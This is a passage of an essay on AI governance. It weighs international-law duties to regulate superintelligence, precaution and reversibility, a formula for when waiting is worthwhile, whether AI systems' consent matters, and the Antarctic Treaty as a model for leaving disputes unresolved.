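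Van de Poel wasn't trying to solve this problem. He mentions the "grey goo" scenario, in which tiny robots copy themselves until they consume the planet, as an unlikely story that distracts from more important questions. He also allows strong moral reasons to override any of his conditions, so a company could argue that future cures justify skipping some of them.

His conditions still lead to a reasonable rule for AI, which is to take only steps whose worst failure people could survive and recover from. Nobody knows exactly which step would break that rule first, which is a good reason for someone other than the company to decide whether to take the next step.

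### What international law already requires

Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, three legal scholars in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate dangerous AI and don't need a new treaty to create one. They reason as follows:

1. Many experts think AI could cause human extinction, though scientists disagree about the probability.
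2. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments endorsed this principle for the environment in 1992, and some later treaties apply it to chemicals and biotechnology.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and activities that could kill people abroad.
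4. The UN Human Rights Committee and regional courts already take a precautionary approach to this duty for some environmental and industrial dangers.
5. So states must regulate AI even though the risk is uncertain.

States would have to assess the danger, license and supervise developers, and make them take precautions. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly argues that a state may be responsible for failing to protect civilians from killers it doesn't control, which might include AI systems.

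The ICJ's climate opinion makes the argument more plausible. Brunnée explains that the risk of environmental harm is enough to create a duty to prevent it, and that the duty becomes more demanding as the harm becomes more likely and more serious. States owe this duty to all other states, so any of them may complain about a breach. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) adds that this duty and a duty to cooperate are both part of customary law, so they apply even to states that haven't joined the climate treaties. If the same rules covered AI, Malawi could complain about what the United States allowed its companies to do.

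But the opinion is about the environment, and lawyers disagree about how far precaution applies elsewhere. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The principle may also permit states to regulate without requiring them to.

The duty to protect life has limits too. In some cases the European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate risk". It has applied this test less strictly to dangerous activities such as running a rubbish tip or a reservoir near people's homes, but engineers understand those dangers much better than anyone understands superintelligence. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which the UN committee considered the threat that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait Islanders in 10 to 15 years. It found no violation of the right to life, partly because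 Australia still had time to act. A government could also claim that it still had time to act on superintelligence, until it was too late.

The right to life can also be a reason to build AI. UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect that right.

Even if the argument succeeds, what it requires is hard to enforce. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, and states have much freedom in how they protect people. The argument relies heavily on the UN committee's general comments, which *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) describes as influential but not formally binding. China hasn't ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States doesn't let individuals complain to the committee.

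A duty to regulate is also much weaker than a duty to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty that would require each country to prohibit the development of superintelligence and any activity that materially advances it. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to the relevant chips. Existing law requires nothing like this. It better supports the claim that a government must assess the danger for itself. If the ICJ's reasoning applies to AI at all, a government that left this assessment to the companies would struggle to defend its position.

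### Settling as little as possible

If people can't consent to the change now, the people managing it could at least avoid decisions that nobody can undo. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect for a long time before doing anything irrevocable. Soares advises the powerful not to decide how the future goes, with the same aim. Keeping decisions reversible helps with the problem of consent because people who dislike a decision can still change it.

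The usual reply is that waiting also closes options. Someone who dies during the delay never gets to choose. Bostrom and colleagues also expect that stopping people from building cheap weapons able to destroy humanity could require extreme surveillance and new forms of global agreement. An authority with those powers might refuse to give them up. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that if governments do nothing, companies will settle many questions with products that become too entrenched to remove.

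Whether waiting is worthwhile depends largely on what people would learn from it. Suppose a project is worth 1 if it goes well and loses *L* if it goes badly, which has probability *p*, and that it looks worth doing on balance. Waiting costs *c* and has a probability *r* of revealing which way it will go. Waiting is then worthwhile if

*c* < *r* × *p* × *L*.

If a project has a 10% chance of causing a loss five times as large as its gain, and waiting gives people a 20% chance of discovering the danger in time, they should wait if the delay would reduce the gain by less than a tenth. If the chance of discovering it is only 2%, they should wait only if the delay would reduce the gain by less than a hundredth. So anyone who wants a pause should be able to say what research would happen during it. If the loss is extinction, it may be so large that the project isn't worth doing on present evidence,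 and then people should wait however little they expect to learn.

Whether AI systems' own consent matters can't be left for later, because people are already acting on an answer. The critic who suggested a panel of 100 people to Barnett would forbid training or using an AI system unless people could be confident that it consents, or that it is too simple for consent to make sense. Barnett takes the concern seriously, but points out that children don't consent to being born either, and would rely on ordinary evidence about whether AI systems resist control. His critic answers that training can remove the resistance without removing the objection. Competition makes this worse, because countries that protect artificial minds could lose business to those that don't, as Bostrom and colleagues warn. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* tries to reconcile rights for AI with human safety, but somebody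 would first have to work out which systems are persons and which are tools. If some are persons, training them to say yes would not give their makers adequate permission.

Governments have left a large question open before. When twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, seven of them claimed parts of the continent and others rejected those claims. The treaty left the dispute unresolved and said that nothing anyone did while it was in force could support or weaken a claim. This was easier than it would be for AI, because nobody's life depended on settling the dispute. But governments could adopt a similar rule that whoever builds superintelligence first gains no lasting right to decide how everyone else lives, and this would not make anyone wait longer for a cure.
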